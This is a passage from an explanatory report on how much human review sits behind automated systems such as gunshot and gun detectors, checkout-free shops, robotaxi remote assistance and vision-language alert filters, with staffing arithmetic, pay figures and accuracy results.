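The calculations so far spread alerts evenly over the day. If four-fifths of them arrived in the 12 busiest hours, a constant eight seats would leave about 26 percent of alerts waiting during those hours. Using 11 seats in the busy half of the day and five in the quiet half would meet the 3 percent target again at the same total cost. Ten-hour shifts help because three of them cover 24 hours with six hours of overlap, which a manager can schedule for the busiest times.

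An exceptional night is much harder to handle. If alerts doubled and the desk still had eight seats, 62 percent of them would wait, for an average of 14 seconds. If they tripled to 2,500 an hour, the reviewers could review only 1,920. After an hour, 580 alerts would be waiting, and a new one would take about 18 minutes to reach a reviewer. The desk would need 18 seats to meet its usual target during such an hour.

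ShotSpotter faces this problem every year, when fireworks set off its microphones. SoundThinking's job advertisement *Manager, Incident Review Center (IRC)* requires managers to be available on the 4th of July and New Year's Eve. Managers also review gunfire, so they can presumably serve as extra reviewers.

The company has also reduced the queue by letting software dismiss more sounds. According to Washington's Metropolitan Police Department, an update in the third quarter of 2019 removed sounds from the reviewers' queue if the algorithm had classified them as something other than gunshots, such as fireworks or helicopters. This saves the most work on the nights when reviewers are busiest. It also means that nobody listens to a gunshot that the software wrongly dismisses, and gunshots are probably easiest to confuse with other sounds when fireworks are going off. A reviewer still heard the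 disputed sound in the Michael Williams case, so the software evidently doesn't dismiss everything it classifies as a firecracker.

### What reviewers earn

Reviewers' pay is close to what the worked example assumes. ZeroEyes offered $25 an hour in Pennsylvania in March 2024, or $52,000 a year. In 2026, SoundThinking's *Service Operation Specialists (3 Openings)* offered $21 to $22 an hour to review ShotSpotter recordings in Washington, DC, or about $44,000 to $46,000 a year. The company's earlier advertisement for the same city, *Incident Review Center*, offered $48,880, so pay for new reviewers there seems to have fallen. *Incident Review Specialist*, for the company's other desk in Fremont, California, offered $23 to $23.50 an hour.

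Taxes and benefits would bring the cost of a $22-an-hour reviewer to roughly $60,000 a year, and a $25-an-hour reviewer would probably cost more. If each reviewer cost $75,000, the desk in the example would cost $288 per camera.

Police analysts who do related work earn more. The Metropolitan Police Department's *Criminal Research Specialist* listed pay of $62,158 to $80,032 in 2025 for a job at Washington's real-time crime centre. Those analysts use ShotSpotter and review surveillance video, but they also search databases and help with investigations.

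### ZeroEyes and the price of school contracts

ZeroEyes doesn't publish how many reviewers it has. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the company had hired more than 150 people by mid-2024. A staff of 150 reviewers could fill about 31 seats around the clock, but ZeroEyes must have filled fewer because it also employs engineers and salespeople. In a news release published by Police Magazine, ZeroEyes says it doubled the size of its operations centre in 2025, which may refer to staff, floor space or both.

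Seminole County's school district in Florida, where a reviewer mistook a clarinet for a rifle, pays ZeroEyes $250,000 for its subscription, Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. If that is the annual price, it is less than the $288,000 needed to staff one seat around the clock under the assumptions above. Wages alone, at $25 an hour, would come to $219,000. The district can afford human review only because it shares the reviewers with thousands of other locations.

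The labour share of Seminole's subscription price depends on how many alerts its cameras produce. At 32 cents each, 100,000 alerts a year would cost $32,000 to review, or 13 percent of the subscription, while 500,000 would cost $160,000, or 64 percent. The district could ask ZeroEyes how many images its reviewers examined, then use that count to estimate the labour share and judge how heavily the service depends on people.

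### What SimpliSafe charges for live reviewers

SimpliSafe's prices come closer to isolating the cost of human review, because some of its home-security plans differ mainly in whether they include the live agents who watch and speak through outdoor cameras. Ramirez (2025), in *SimpliSafe Home Security System 2026*, lists these monthly prices:

| Plan | Live agents for outdoor cameras | Price |
|---|---|---|
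| Core | None | $32.99 |
| Pro | 8 pm to 6 am | $49.99 |
| Pro Plus | All day | $79.99 |

Customers pay $17 a month for ten hours of cover each night and another $30 for the remaining 14 hours. Daytime cover costs about a quarter more per hour, perhaps because more people come to the door.

If SimpliSafe makes a profit on the service, the extra $17 a month is a rough upper limit on the labour cost. A reviewer who costs $60,000 a year costs about $29 per paid hour, so $17 would pay for at most 35 minutes a month. If SimpliSafe's reviewers were busy 43 percent of the time, like those in the eight-seat example, they would spend at most 15 of those minutes watching and talking to visitors. So the face matching and restricted hours described earlier help keep the price down as well as reducing false positives.

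### ShotSpotter's price and SoundThinking's margins

ShotSpotter can cost a city up to $95,000 per square mile a year, the Associated Press reported. The average is about $63,500, based on the annual recurring revenue of $67.6 million and live coverage of 1,064 square miles given for ShotSpotter in SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Neither price includes the time police spend on alerts.

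ShotSpotter doesn't report what its reviewers cost, but other figures allow an estimate of their workload. The company published 291,726 alerts in 2021, according to the Associated Press. If reviewers accepted 35 percent of the sounds they heard, as they did in Houston, they listened to about 830,000 sounds that year, or an average of 95 an hour. At 30 seconds per sound, the work would have filled less than one reviewer's time on average.

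The desk must have many more seats than that, because it has to handle busy nights and operates from two cities. If it averages ten seats, it would need 48 reviewers. At $60,000 each, they would cost about $2.9 million a year, which is 4 percent of ShotSpotter's revenue, or $2,700 per square mile. Even 100 reviewers, a third of the company's 305 employees, would cost only 9 percent of revenue.

Most of the price therefore pays for things other than human review. SoundThinking's cost of revenues also includes sensor depreciation, communications, computing, customer support and forensic services. It totaled $47.1 million across all products in 2025, leaving a gross margin of 54 percent, down from 56 percent in 2024. The company spent another $26.1 million on sales and marketing and had a net loss of $9.4 million.

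SoundThinking would have to cut about $16 million from its direct costs to reach its target gross margin of 70 percent at its 2025 revenue. Dismissing every reviewer would save perhaps $3 million to $6 million, so most of the cut would have to come from other costs. Reviewers probably make up a larger share of costs for camera vendors that use their customers' existing cameras, because those vendors have no sensor network to pay for.

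### Shifts, time targets and stress

SoundThinking tells applicants that the work involves long periods of sitting, talking and listening "under conditions that are often stressful". Reviewers work four shifts a week at the office. The Washington job has shifts from 4 am to noon or from 1 pm to 9 pm, and SoundThinking has also advertised a night shift in Fremont from 9 pm to 5 am. The company can change or extend shifts with notice, require overtime and keep reviewers at work during a declared emergency.

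Reviewers also have to be fast. SoundThinking says alerts typically go out within about 45 seconds of the gunfire. Managers monitor the team's performance figures and correct problems immediately.

ShotSpotter's reviewers listen to possible gunshots, answer customers' questions, record cases and report faulty equipment. A staffing calculation that counts only review time would underestimate the number of people needed, because a reviewer who is helping a police department with its software can't immediately judge a new sound.

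ZeroEyes' reviewers work longer shifts and take turns covering weekends and holidays. In an older advertisement, ZeroEyes asked them to monitor alerts on a screen "for hours at a time". For most of them, the strain probably comes from staying alert for a gun that seldom appears.

ShotSpotter's reviewers encounter violence far more often. The 2021 total is about 800 published alerts a day, so with ten seats and three shifts, each reviewer would confirm about 27 recordings of gunfire per shift. The recordings are short, which should limit how often reviewers hear a victim, but managers have to deal with mass shootings and incidents involving police officers, and some of those recordings must be distressing. Reviewers who watch live video of break-ins or assaults may see more of what happens to the victims. An employer can reduce the harm by letting a reviewer leave the desk after a serious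 incident, but only if it has budgeted for someone to take over.

Nearly all of these details come from employers. SoundThinking says less than 13 percent of its staff left in 2025 and that it has been a certified "Great Place to Work" for seven years. Those claims cover engineers and salespeople as well as reviewers, whose turnover could be much higher. Valdez's manual contains instructions for reviewers but doesn't describe how they felt about the work. A buyer could learn more by asking for the reviewers' own turnover, overtime and sick-leave figures, and by talking to several of them without a manager present.

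Turnover also costs money. If the 38-person desk in the example trained its reviewers for two months, as ShotSpotter does, and lost 13 percent of its staff each year, it would spend about $50,000 a year paying trainees. At 40 percent, it would spend about $150,000, and new reviewers would judge more of the alerts.

### Outsourcing and offshore desks

Vendors can place reviewers far from the cameras. SoundThinking says its staff can review sounds from anywhere with a fast internet connection, though it requires them to come to the office. Its American reviewers handle recordings from South Africa, Brazil, Uruguay and the Bahamas. Late evening in South Africa is afternoon in Washington, so recordings from there can arrive when American cities are quieter.

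Time zones can also make night work easier. When it is midnight in Pennsylvania, it is early evening in Hawaii, where ZeroEyes has its second centre. Staff there can cover several hours of the mainland's night without working overnight themselves.

ZeroEyes advertises its operations centre as the industry's only one that is fully in-house and based in the United States, which suggests that some customers worry about outsourcing. They have reason to, because Ring's contractors in Ukraine could see every customer's videos. But some of the worst abuses involved Ring's own employees, so strict access controls matter more than whether reviewers are contractors or work abroad.

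If offshore reviewers cost $20,000 each instead of $60,000, a vendor would save about $1.5 million a year on the desk with 10,000 cameras, or $154 per camera.

But small differences in accuracy can outweigh that saving. If reviewers wrongly accept one in 1,000 of the 20,000 daily alerts, they dispatch about 20 false alarms a day. At $5,000 of harm each, as in earlier examples, those alarms do about $37 million of harm a year, or 16 times the cost of the reviewers. An offshore desk that made 5 percent more of these mistakes would do more harm than it saved. The same is true of a cheaper desk in the next town, because shorter training and tighter time targets can cause mistakes anywhere. The vendor keeps the savings while schools and police bear most of the harm, which is another reason to set accuracy targets in the contract.

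## What human help reveals about checkout-free shops and driverless cars

Outsiders often judge how well a machine works alone by counting the people who support it, a method that works at the extremes. A company with one remote worker for every driverless car could be driving them all by remote control, but one worker for every 40 cars would be too few to do that. Between those extremes, the amount of human help depends on both what the machine can do and what the company chooses to check.

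### Why a review rate is not an error rate

People check machines' decisions for many reasons besides correcting mistakes. A company may review a random sample to measure quality, or label ordinary cases to train the next version of its software. It may have set the machine to send cases to a person even when the uncertainty is small. Regulations may also require human staff. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three driverless cars, according to a commentator quoted by Human Progress, so a Chinese company's staff numbers could reflect that rule more than how often its cars need help.

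If reviewers are always right, the machine's error rate before review is:

error rate = review rate × override rate + (1 − review rate) × error rate of unreviewed decisions

Suppose people review 70 percent of a machine's decisions and change 5 percent of the decisions they review, and 1 percent of the unreviewed decisions are wrong. The machine's error rate is then 3.8 percent. If reviewers changed half of the decisions they saw, the error rate would be about 35 percent at the same review rate.

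A low review rate can also mislead. An overconfident machine rarely refers decisions to people, however often it is wrong. If people review only 1 percent of its decisions and a tenth of the rest are wrong, its error rate is about 10 percent.

A company gets the best evidence by recording the machine's answer before anyone reviews it. The company can then count how often reviewers change the answer, and have someone else check a random sample of reviewed and unreviewed decisions.

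### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Just Walk Out is Amazon's system for shops without checkouts. Cameras, sensors and software track what shoppers take, and shoppers pay automatically when they leave. In May 2023, The Information reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system in mid-2022. They labelled images and videos to train the software, and double-checked some transactions. According to the report, there were about 700 reviews for every 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50.

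The story attracted little attention until April 2024, when a distorted version spread online, claiming that more than 1,000 people in India were watching shoppers as they walked around. Wooden (2024), in *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, quotes Amazon's reply that its staff "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". Amazon said that algorithms produce the receipts and that staff label shopping data to improve them, as they do for other AI systems.

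Amazon denied something The Information had not reported. It had already acknowledged to The Information that staff in India validated some transactions, although it disputed how many people worked there. In the statement Wooden quotes, Amazon also acknowledges that human reviewers are common where accuracy matters. It gives no review rate, so the statement neither confirms nor corrects the figure of 700.

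Amazon probably wasn't reviewing so many sales only to collect training examples. If it had been, it could have met its target by reviewing fewer. It reviewed between 14 and 35 times as many as it wanted, which suggests it thought many of the reviews were necessary to charge people correctly. The software may still have been right about most of those sales, but with too little confidence to charge for them without a review.

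A few doubtful items can send a large share of sales to reviewers. Suppose a sale needs review if the software is unsure about any item, and that doubts about different items are independent:

share of sales reviewed = 1 − (1 − share of doubtful items)ⁿ

Here n is the number of items in the basket. With ten items, 70 percent of sales would need review if the software were unsure about only 11 percent of items. With three items and the same software, 30 percent of sales would need review. For only 5 percent of ten-item sales to need review, the software could be unsure about only one item in 200.

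This arithmetic favours small shops, and Amazon has moved Just Walk Out towards them. In April 2024 it said that customers in its larger stores preferred the Dash Cart, a trolley that tracks what they put in it, and that Just Walk Out suited shops where people "grab the small number of items they need". Amazon cited customers' preferences, so the change doesn't prove that large baskets caused too many reviews.

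Wooden wondered what the point of an automated system is if people have to look after it. One answer is that those people may still cost less than cashiers. Suppose, with invented values, that a review takes three minutes and a reviewer costs $10 an hour, so each review costs 50 cents. At the 2022 rate of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, review would cost 35 cents a sale, compared with about 67 cents for a cashier who costs $20 an hour and spends two minutes on each customer. At Amazon's target, review would cost no more than 2.5 cents a sale. The savings would also have to pay for the cameras and sensors.

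Amazon still sells Just Walk Out to other retailers. VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) describes a new installation at a college shop in Washington state in September 2026. The review rate may have changed a great deal since mid-2022. A retailer considering the system should ask how many receipts people check now and how many they change.

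### How remote helpers assist driverless cars

People in distant offices help driverless vehicles, usually by giving advice. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, might advise a truck that reaches an unusual road closure. The truck's software follows the advice only if it can do so safely, and nobody can steer, brake or accelerate the truck remotely. If no one answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

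Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, has a similar system. A car in an ambiguous situation sends a request, and any available helper with the right training can answer it, since helpers aren't assigned to watch particular cars. The software can use or reject the answer. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.

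Tesla gives its helpers more power. As a last resort, they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about remote help in February 2026, Waymo said the average time between a request and an answer was "a matter of seconds". That is too slow to prevent a collision. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour covers about 150 feet in three seconds, so it has to detect a pedestrian and brake on its own.

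Waymo's crash record is fairly good evidence that its cars can handle split-second driving alone. Waymo reports that in 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The record is weaker evidence of how well the cars can interpret a confusing scene when they have time to stop and ask a person for help.

### What Waymo's staffing implies

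Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) contains enough information to calculate a limit on how much help the cars get. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time. The fleet of 3,000 cars drove over four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so:

4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 staff hours = about 340 miles per staff hour

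If each request takes 30 seconds, one person can answer at most 120 an hour, so the cars could have received at most one answer every 2.8 miles. If staff were busy a quarter of the time, the cars received one every 11 miles. The fleet drives about ten miles per ride, so that is slightly less than one answer per ride.

The general formula is:

miles per answer = 340 × seconds per request ÷ (3,600 × share of time staff are busy)

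| Time per request | Staff always busy | Busy 75% of the time | Busy 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 miles | 1.3 miles | 3.8 miles |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 miles | 3.8 miles | 11 miles |
| 2 minutes | 11 miles | 15 miles | 45 miles |

The "always busy" column gives the most help that 70 people could provide at each speed. The true amount could be far lower, but Waymo doesn't publish how long requests take or how busy its staff are.

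Staff can answer quickly and still be busy most of the time. By the Erlang C formula used earlier for review desks, if demand were steady, 70 people could be busy 75 percent of the time while only 1.4 percent of requests had to wait. In practice, demand rises and falls through the day. The 70 also include the specialists who deal with collisions, police and towing, which leaves less staff time for ordinary requests.

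The limit applies to human answers, and the cars may send requests much more often. Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before a person answers. If they resolved four out of five, one human answer every 11 miles would mean one request every 2.3 miles.

The commentator quoted by Human Progress cites the ratio of 70 people to 3,000 cars as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio does rule out routine remote driving. But if each request takes 30 seconds, the staff could answer up to three or four requests on every ride, and the ratio is equally consistent with one answer in every 100 rides.

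Waymo's fleet has since grown by half. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. If each car still drove as far and only 70 people were on duty, the fleet would cover about 510 miles per staff hour, and staff could answer at most one 30-second request every 4.2 miles. If Waymo had hired helpers in proportion to its cars, that limit wouldn't have changed. No newer staff count seems to be public.

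Waymo's mileage reports are inconclusive. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives more than 220 million miles through March, which implies that the cars drove about 50 million in the three months ending in March, or 3.8 million a week. That looks like a decline from February, but the safety reports cover only five metropolitan areas and leave out Waymo's newer cities.

### The rates that companies won't disclose

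Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their vehicles use remote help and what proportion of those sessions change the vehicle's plan. None would disclose how often staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Their explanations differed:

- Waymo told Markey that the figures were trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress. It also called the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding how well its software performs, because a car may ask even when it can confidently proceed.
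- May Mobility said that its rate changes quickly and that, without standard definitions, comparing companies could be misleading. It also treated the figure as confidential.
- Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial confidentiality.
- Tesla skipped the question and said that some answers would reveal trade secrets.
- Aurora said only that the frequency "varies".
- Motional and Zoox described how their helpers work without giving a rate.

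May Mobility is right about definitions, because a Waymo helper who checks for litter and a Tesla employee who drives a car out of a junction could each count as one session. But companies could solve this by publishing a separate count for each kind of help.

Waymo's objection applies to only half of Markey's question. Precautionary requests raise the total number of sessions but not the number in which a person changed the car's plan. The latter would be far better evidence of how much the cars depend on people. Waymo's concern about competitors is more plausible, though a regulator could collect the figures confidentially.

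Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. If other kinds of request stayed equally common per mile, total requests per mile fell by about 89 percent. If the others became more common, the total fell by less or even rose. The percentages show which problem Motional improved on, but determining how much help its cars need overall would require counts of requests and miles.

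California's experience supports the companies' view that raw counts can mislead. The state used to require companies to report every "disengagement", or exit from autonomous mode, by a test car. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped this requirement because the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and did not provide "meaningful safety insights".

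California's new reporting rules focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, along with collisions and miles travelled, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Counts of immobilised vehicles should be especially useful because they include cars that got stuck when help was late or didn't work, though they will miss cars that a helper rescued quickly.

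The best-known figures for remote help are from 2023 and concern Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later stopped funding. The New York Times reported that staff assisted Cruise's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said people helped the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. The two ranges are consistent if the cars averaged 10 miles per hour and each session lasted about 36 seconds.

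At Cruise's rates, Waymo's staff would have had 41 to 82 minutes of work per hour on duty in February 2026. Waymo's cars therefore probably needed human help less often than Cruise's did, unless Waymo's staff work much faster.

### When many cars ask at once

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars requested human help faster than people could answer. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to congestion.

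Waymo had set up these checks out of caution, according to its post as republished in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025). If so, the cars may have been able to cross many more signals safely without asking. But a car that waits for an answer depends on it, even if it didn't need to ask. Waymo doesn't say how many of the 7,000 crossings involved a helper.

Even a large team can fall behind quickly. Suppose 500 cars requested help at the same moment, and 70 people, all free, took 30 seconds per request. The last car would wait three and a half minutes for someone to look at its request, and it might then face the same problem at the next junction.

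Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo's managers decided how many people would be available to answer the requests for help that its software triggered.

Faster answers might not have cleared every street, because some robotaxis were blocking others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that helpers may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote help.

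The outage is also better evidence of the cars' autonomy than an average help rate. When human helpers answered late, the cars could still stop without crashing, but some couldn't get out of the way. A regulator could test this by disconnecting a few cars from their helpers on a closed course and seeing which situations the cars could get out of on their own.

### The school bus in Austin

Remote help can also turn a correct decision into a mistake. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction.

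NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened next:

1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent a request to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
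3. Another car passed the bus.
4. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. The safety board is still investigating and hasn't determined the cause.

Markey's report says the incident casts doubt on companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The incident does show a weakness in those assurances. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. But a car sends a person a factual question because its software can't answer it confidently, so it may have little evidence for rejecting a wrong answer.

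The car could still take account of how often helpers make mistakes. Suppose it was 90 percent sure that the signals were active, and that helpers answer such questions wrongly one time in 100. After a "No", there would still be an 8 percent chance that the signals were active:

odds = 9 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) = 0.09, or about 1 to 11

An 8 percent chance of driving past children who may be crossing the road is too high when waiting takes less than a minute or so. The car could wait until the stop arms folded, or ask a second person. Requiring two people to agree before the car moves would prevent most careless mistakes, but it would delay the traffic behind for longer.

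Markey also asks in his report whether the helper had a US driving licence or received outdated information over a slow connection. This helper was in Michigan, but about half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines, and Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to use overseas staff. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for its overseas ones, which is small compared with the seconds a person takes to answer. For stationary cars, testing how accurately helpers in each place answer questions would be more useful than limiting the delay.

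The Austin school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses during the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Waymo said that by 17 November 2025 it had completed a software update to fix the problem. On 6 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025.

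It isn't clear how many of these cars requested help before passing a bus. If most did, Waymo needs better helpers or a safer way of using their answers. If most didn't, more helpers would make no difference, because the software made the mistake without flagging any uncertainty. Mistakes of this kind don't show up in the help rate. The same question applies to the recalls Rivers describes, which followed incidents where Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

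### Asking when unsure and checking every alert

Waymo's cars select which situations to send to a person, like the learning-to-defer systems described earlier. At a typical gun-detection desk, people check every alert, however confident the software is. This difference makes the two review rates almost impossible to compare.

The hypothetical gun detector sends ten of its ten million daily pictures to a reviewer, or one in a million, while Just Walk Out had 700 reviews per 1,000 sales. But the gun detector depends on people more than its low review rate suggests, because it can't call the police without a person. It is fairer to compare how many of each system's consequential actions people check. They approve every dispatched gun alarm, whereas they checked at most about 70 percent of Amazon's sales in mid-2022.

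Better software also affects the two arrangements differently. A car sends fewer requests for help as its software becomes more certain about dark traffic signals, and Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen over time. A better gun detector sends fewer false alerts, but people still check every alert it sends. Even the override rate depends heavily on the company's choices, such as the loose threshold used in Queensland.

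An alarm company could ask people only about doubtful alerts, as driverless cars do, and let the software send the rest straight to the police. That would be safe only if high scores were reliable. Waymo can check its software's confidence against millions of miles of driving every week, but the same check could take ZeroEyes years because it confirms so few guns. If nobody answers a car's request for help, the car can usually stop and wait, though this blocks a lane. An alarm system has no fallback that safe, because waiting may leave a gunman undisturbed and acting without an answer may send armed officers to a child with a clarinet.

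## Handing review to software, and the laws that require people

An alarm company that doesn't trust its detector to call the police can still use a second program to dismiss some of the detector's false alerts. The detector has to process millions of pictures with little computation for each, so it is usually a small model that recognises a few kinds of object. The second program processes only the alerts, so it can be larger and slower. In 2026 it is often a vision-language model, which takes pictures or video with written instructions and responds in text.

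### How a second model reviews an alert

Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, describe a prototype home monitor for older people that works this way:

1. A heat-sensing camera and a microphone run all the time. Simple software reacts to a sudden sound combined with movement, or to a large movement alone.
2. The system cuts a clip that usually starts three seconds before that moment and ends 15 seconds after it.
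3. It sends the clip to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with three sentences of instructions about what counts as a fall.
4. The model answers whether someone fell, where the person ended up and why it thinks so.
5. Ordinary software applies a fixed rule: a person who ended up on furniture did not fall. If the verdict is still a fall, the device asks aloud whether the person is all right.

At a security desk, the software's instructions can include information that a motion sensor lacks, such as a site rule that cleaners may be in the stockroom until 10 pm. The software can then close the alert, move it up or down the queue, or pass it to a reviewer with a note. Closing alerts saves the most work, but if the model misjudges a real event and closes the alert, nobody sees it.

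### What vendors sell

Ambient.ai, which sells software that analyses security-camera footage, advertises "automated threat detection and visual verification" on its page *Prevent security incidents with computer vision intelligence*. In *Security Will Be Agentic* (Lasky, 2026), the company's chief technology officer argues that AI should move from generating alerts to reasoning about context and assessing threats. Rothman (2026), in *The Machine That Watches Everything*, says the platform "thinks like a security operator". Allegion Ventures led the company's latest funding round, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Allegion Ventures Makes Second Strategic Investment in Ambient.ai* (2026).

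Other companies make similar offers. *Solink AI Agents* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) describes software agents with roles and permissions that "take action alongside" security staff. *The Judgment Gap* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026), a paper sponsored by Cobalt AI, argues that a company's own policy separates routine alarms from those that need a person.

These descriptions cover what is for sale but not how well it works. "Verification" could mean anything from adding a caption to closing the alert. A buyer would need to know which alerts the software closes without a person, and how many real events it closed by mistake in tests.

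### What researchers have measured

Many of the models researchers have tested too often classify abnormal footage as normal. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, on short surveillance clips. With general instructions, the model usually caught fewer than 10 percent of the abnormal clips in one dataset. When the instructions listed the kinds of event to look for, it caught 53 percent at best, and 81 percent of the clips it flagged were abnormal.

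Newer and larger models also miss a lot. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on frames from wildfire cameras. The models found smoke in 51–64 percent of the frames that contained it. Giving them a reference frame for comparison raised the range to 55–74 percent, but increased false positives for four of the models.

*Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (Yagersew, 2026) tested a model on staged shoplifting. The model caught 51 of 86 thefts and wrongly flagged 6 of 83 ordinary shoppers. Yagersew blames the misses on showing the model only five frames from each clip and expects better results in a live shop, which is plausible but untested.

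Some models instead flag too many safe scenes. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested models on images of construction workers near excavators. One model flagged 300 of the 355 images in which the worker was in danger, but also 263 of the 355 in which the worker stood outside the danger zone. Another flagged all 710. A model like that would close almost no alerts, so it would save reviewers little work.

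Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MonitorVLM-v2*, trained a small model to recognise breaches of 35 safety rules in a mine. Its precision was 88 percent, but that figure depends on a test set in which 732 of the 862 events were real violations. The model wrongly flagged 75 of the other 130. If only one event in 100 were a violation, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1 percent.

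| Test | Material | Real events caught | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junca and Junca | Staged falls, excluding falls from bed | 67% | 0 of 499 |
| Yagersew | Staged shoplifting | 59% | 7% |
| *AI4Fire* | Wildfire smoke, six models | 51–64% | 0–2.4% |
| *Co-Occurrence Priors* | Workers near excavators, two models | 85% and 100% | 74% and 100% |
| Wu and colleagues | Safety violations in a mine | 75% | 58% |

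Junca and Junca work for the company developing the fall monitor, and Yagersew works for the developer of the shoplifting system, so all three had a reason to hope for good results. Even so, a model with these figures would be a poor filter for gun alerts. In the earlier example, the detector and reviewer together caught 85.5 percent of guns. Adding a second model that closed a third of the real alerts would reduce that to about 57 percent, while one that closed only 1 percent would reduce it to 84.6 percent.

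Some second checks do remove many false positives. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), Gemini 4 reviewed alerts about possible attacks on computer networks and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Of the 170 alerts it closed, 109 belonged to real attacks, but each of those attacks had set off at least one other alert that stayed open. Security cameras may provide the same backup when a gunman walks past six of them, but not when he appears on only one.

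A second check doesn't always need a large model. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that false fire alarms fell from 52 to 4 percent, mainly because the system waited until a detection had lasted several frames.

### Results in a home and a mine

Junca and Junca also tested their monitor in an occupied room. During 76 hours of ordinary life, Gemini flagged none of 395 clips as a fall. Two conventional detectors, built on laboratory data, flagged 45 and 76 of the same clips, or about 14 and 24 false alarms a day. But Gemini caught only four of the nine staged falls visible to the camera, while the conventional detectors caught six and seven.

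In the mine, Wu and colleagues' system monitored ten cameras for four months and found 89 confirmed violations, while inspectors watching the same cameras found 32. The software ran 24 hours a day and the inspectors worked 18, so it found about twice as many per hour of coverage. It detected 25 of the 32 violations that the inspectors found, or 78 percent. The number that both missed is unknown.

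In the mine, a person confirmed each prediction before it went on record, and when the model's confidence was low, an expert chose from its three most likely answers. The software did not replace anyone. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) also leave the decision to people. They ran four models on 950 videos of crimes and accidents. The most reliable one cut review time by more than 85 percent. It flagged something in more than 66 percent of the videos, so about a third would have reached an investigator with nothing marked.

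### Small changes to the instructions

The written instructions work like a threshold, but the effect of changing them is harder to predict. Junca and Junca had instructed Gemini that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. When they deleted that sentence, the share of staged laboratory falls by two test subjects that Gemini caught rose from 69 to 83 percent, and it caught all nine visible falls in the home instead of four. It raised no false alarms in a sample of ordinary clips, but it started to count people lying down on purpose as falls.

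Replacing the model can matter just as much. With identical instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 86 percent of the falls by the same two people, version 3.7 caught 80 percent and version 3.8 caught 69 percent. A vendor that automatically switched to the newest version would have missed more falls. Sending the same request to the same model twice also produced different verdicts for 4 percent of the laboratory clips.

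Numerical thresholds don't transfer between models either. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) set two public fire detectors to the same threshold of 0.5. One missed 17.3 percent of images with fire or smoke, and the other missed 8.4 percent.

### Cost and speed

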